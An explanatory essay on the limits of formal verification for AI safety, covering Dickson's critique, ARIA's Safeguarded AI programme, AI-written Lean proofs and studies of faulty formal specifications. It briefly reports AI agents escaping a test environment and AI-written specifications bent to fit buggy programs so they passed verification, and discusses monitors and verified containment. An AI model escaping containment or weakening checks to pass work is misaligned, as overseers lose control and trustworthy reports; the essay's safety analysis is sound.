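Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such gaps defeat formal verification against the threats people worry about most, mainly because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the code was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that a bad transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and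 Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

The most worrying cases also involve people and other living things, which nobody can model accurately. Dickson's example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. He thinks that predicting exactly what a new virus does to someone would require simulating the virus and the person's whole body for years. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of a real body to start from. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take up more than a million petabytes at that rate.

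Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Even a perfect simulation wouldn't settle what counts as harm. Dickson asks how a chatbot could be proved never to misinform anybody. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with the wrong caption, and the chatbot's makers can't know where its answers will end up.

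His last objection concerns trust. Anyone can check a mathematical proof, but the owner of a DNA machine also has to know that their machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden back door. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can't even inspect the machine.

### What the proponents answer

One defender of the proposals replied that Dickson was attacking a claim nobody had made, since the aim was never to prove that arbitrary DNA is harmless. According to the defender, the aim was to build a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or an AI chip that stops working outside a permitted area.

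This is a good reply, because comparison with a list doesn't require simulating the human body. But it also gives up a lot of protection, since a machine that refuses every virus on the list may still make a new one, which a very capable AI might design. Dickson also had some reason to read the proposals as he did, since he quotes a promise to keep the risk of harmful uses below a set bound for any given sequence.

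Other supporters said that the slow uptake of formal methods in the past was a poor guide to their future use, since AI would make proofs far easier to produce just as attackers became more dangerous. Dickson agreed that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but he thought most of the difficulty came earlier, in writing the model and the specification, where decades of expert work had not been enough.

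### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this design since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA originally planned to show advanced AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that requires such guarantees.

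ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning research to give AI models the skills the plan required, but it stopped this strand shortly before applications closed. It explained in November that it now expected commercial models to gain many of those skills as they improved (ARIA, 2025).

In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves the £18 million into open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. She also reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme, which ends in late 2027, now tries to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight new projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are secure. Their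 targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents.

Dickson already accepted that proofs work for software, so the first part of the new plan is much easier to defend against his objections than the old plan. An earlier American military programme is also a good precedent. Attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems with formally verified components, including a helicopter that carried people, and the components withstood the attacks. However, the proofs covered only the software's resistance to attack, not whether the helicopter would stay in the air.

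Ammann still hopes to extend the method to power grids, medical devices and clinical trials. Her plan includes a monitor that compares new observations with the world model while the system runs. In the clinic, the monitor would detect that the temperature had risen 2 degrees in a minute, which the model rules out, and could sound an alarm or hand over to a backup. People would then know that the guarantee no longer held, although the monitor wouldn't restore it. QACI can't have such a monitor, because nobody will ever observe what Ana would have written.

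In the plan, Ammann also concedes much of what Dickson said about specifications and trust. She expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She lists as open problems how to decide which risks are acceptable to the people they affect, and how an outsider can tell that a proof applies to the system in front of them.

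### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

Proofs about large systems used to take experts years. In 2026 they became much faster to write, at least in pure mathematics. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a joint effort to write such a proof, which they expected to take years. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

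Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents produced a third as much text as in the first run and a proof a seventh as long. But the researchers had given them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with the definitions those statements used and 47 smaller results from the first proof. The agents therefore had much less to decide about what to prove.

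The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was harder because nobody had a proof to translate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Other people confirmed it within a day. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

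Such a checker works without any trust in the AI or understanding of its ideas. A logical flaw had been found in Lean earlier in the year, so people ran several checkers written in different languages. Two of these have been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

This largely answers the objection that finding and checking proofs would take too long. It may also help with modelling, because engineers who can get proofs easily could use a world model with thousands of parts, or prove the same result under many different models. How far the success carries over to ordinary software is less clear, but ARIA's new projects should provide some evidence.

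### Stating the right theorem

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

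That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure exposes the error. A statement that is true but too weak is much worse. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem, which implies that a continuous function on a closed, bounded range reaches a highest value. If a translator swaps two phrases, the statement becomes that for every point there is some point at least as high. This is trivially true, because each point is as high as itself, so a prover will accept it at once.

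The clinic could make the same mistake. A useful specification would require the temperature never to exceed one fixed, safe limit. If the clinic instead wrote that at every moment there is some limit that the temperature does not exceed, the specification would be met however hot the refrigerator became.

Experts can make such errors too. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes their work on the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The function is undefined at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so it is given an arbitrary value there. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which retells their account, Loeffler's first version didn't exclude the point 1, and two colleagues noticed. The omission did no harm because the arbitrary value wasn't zero. If it had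 been, the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The Riemann Hypothesis is still close to the best case for checking a specification. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relies on a statement that experts had already examined in Mathlib, Lean's main library. A person has to read about twenty lines, including those for the related results that Alpöge proved, to know what the 17 million lines establish. For another recent proof, the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of symmetry), the definitions alone take about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions. He thought the AI's success in proving the statement was the best evidence that the statement was right.

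That kind of evidence is weaker for a safety specification. Mathematicians already knew that the classification was true, so a wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail. Nobody knows in advance that an AI system is safe, so a successful proof may mean either that the system is safe or that the definition of harm left something out. However, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cites studies of industrial projects in which a substantial share of the problems found during proof attempts were errors in the specification. Attempting a proof therefore exposes mistakes, but mainly those that make the proof harder.

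### How often AI gets specifications wrong

If AI can write the proofs, perhaps it can write the specifications as well. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,403 short programs from programming contests, 903 of which contained mistakes. Each AI model received a program and the task in ordinary English, but was not told whether the program was correct. It then wrote a formal specification for a verifier to check.

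Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a faulty program returns the last one. A faithful specification requires the result to be a number from the list that no other number in the list exceeds, so the program fails the check. The program would pass a weak specification, which requires only that the result be in the list, and a misled one, which contains the same error as the program and requires the last number.

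GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the study. Its results on the 903 faulty programs were:

| Specification | Programs |
|---|---|
| Faithful to the task | 235 |
| Wrong in some way, but the program failed the check | 156 |
| Misled by the bug, so the program passed | 27 |
| Too weak, so the program passed | 6 |
| Too complicated or unclear to classify | 303 |
| Not valid code | 176 |

Wang and colleagues could confirm a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The verifier approved 33 of the faulty programs, and these cases matter most for safety. They account for about 4.5 per cent of the valid specifications. In most of them, the AI had adjusted the specification to fit the program being checked.

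These figures probably understate what the best models can do now, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and stronger models have come out since. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on a related task, translating 227 theorems from university textbooks into Lean, and measured how often the result was valid code but didn't state the intended theorem. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2 per cent of them, but only 57.7 per cent passed as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap came from real errors. Feedback from Lean helped the agent write valid code, but nearly half of the extra valid translations had the wrong meaning.

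Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did far better. An older model acting as judge rejected 54 of their translations, but a closer review found that only 4 of these were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work, and the review didn't cover translations that the judge had accepted. Even so, the best models now seem to make few errors when they translate a textbook theorem.

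Textbook theorems, however, are already precise, unlike an instruction such as "don't harm anyone." Even with better translation, the clinic would still have to decide whether it should also protect the cooler, and a government would still have to decide how much risk from a power grid is acceptable. Shuvendu Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats turning what people want into a formal statement as a grand challenge in its own right. It reports the promising result that a single well-chosen rule about a whole component can replace hundreds of rules about its parts, which leaves people far less to read. AI could also show the clinic's staff odd cases that the draft specification allows, such as the worn-out cooler, and ask whether they mind.

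### A verified box

Proof is better suited to containing an AI than to defining harm, because much of the container is software. Engineers could try to prove that a program inside it can send data out only through one channel. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 show why such a proof would be useful. Leake's plan for QACI depends on such a container.

The proof would still assume that the hardware works as described and that nobody has plugged in an extra cable. It also wouldn't cover what people do with the output. A proof that a command left the box by the permitted channel gives no assurance about the second AI that Leake expects the command to launch. To check the command itself, the builders would need to specify what a powerful AI may do anywhere, which is the problem narrower specifications were meant to avoid.
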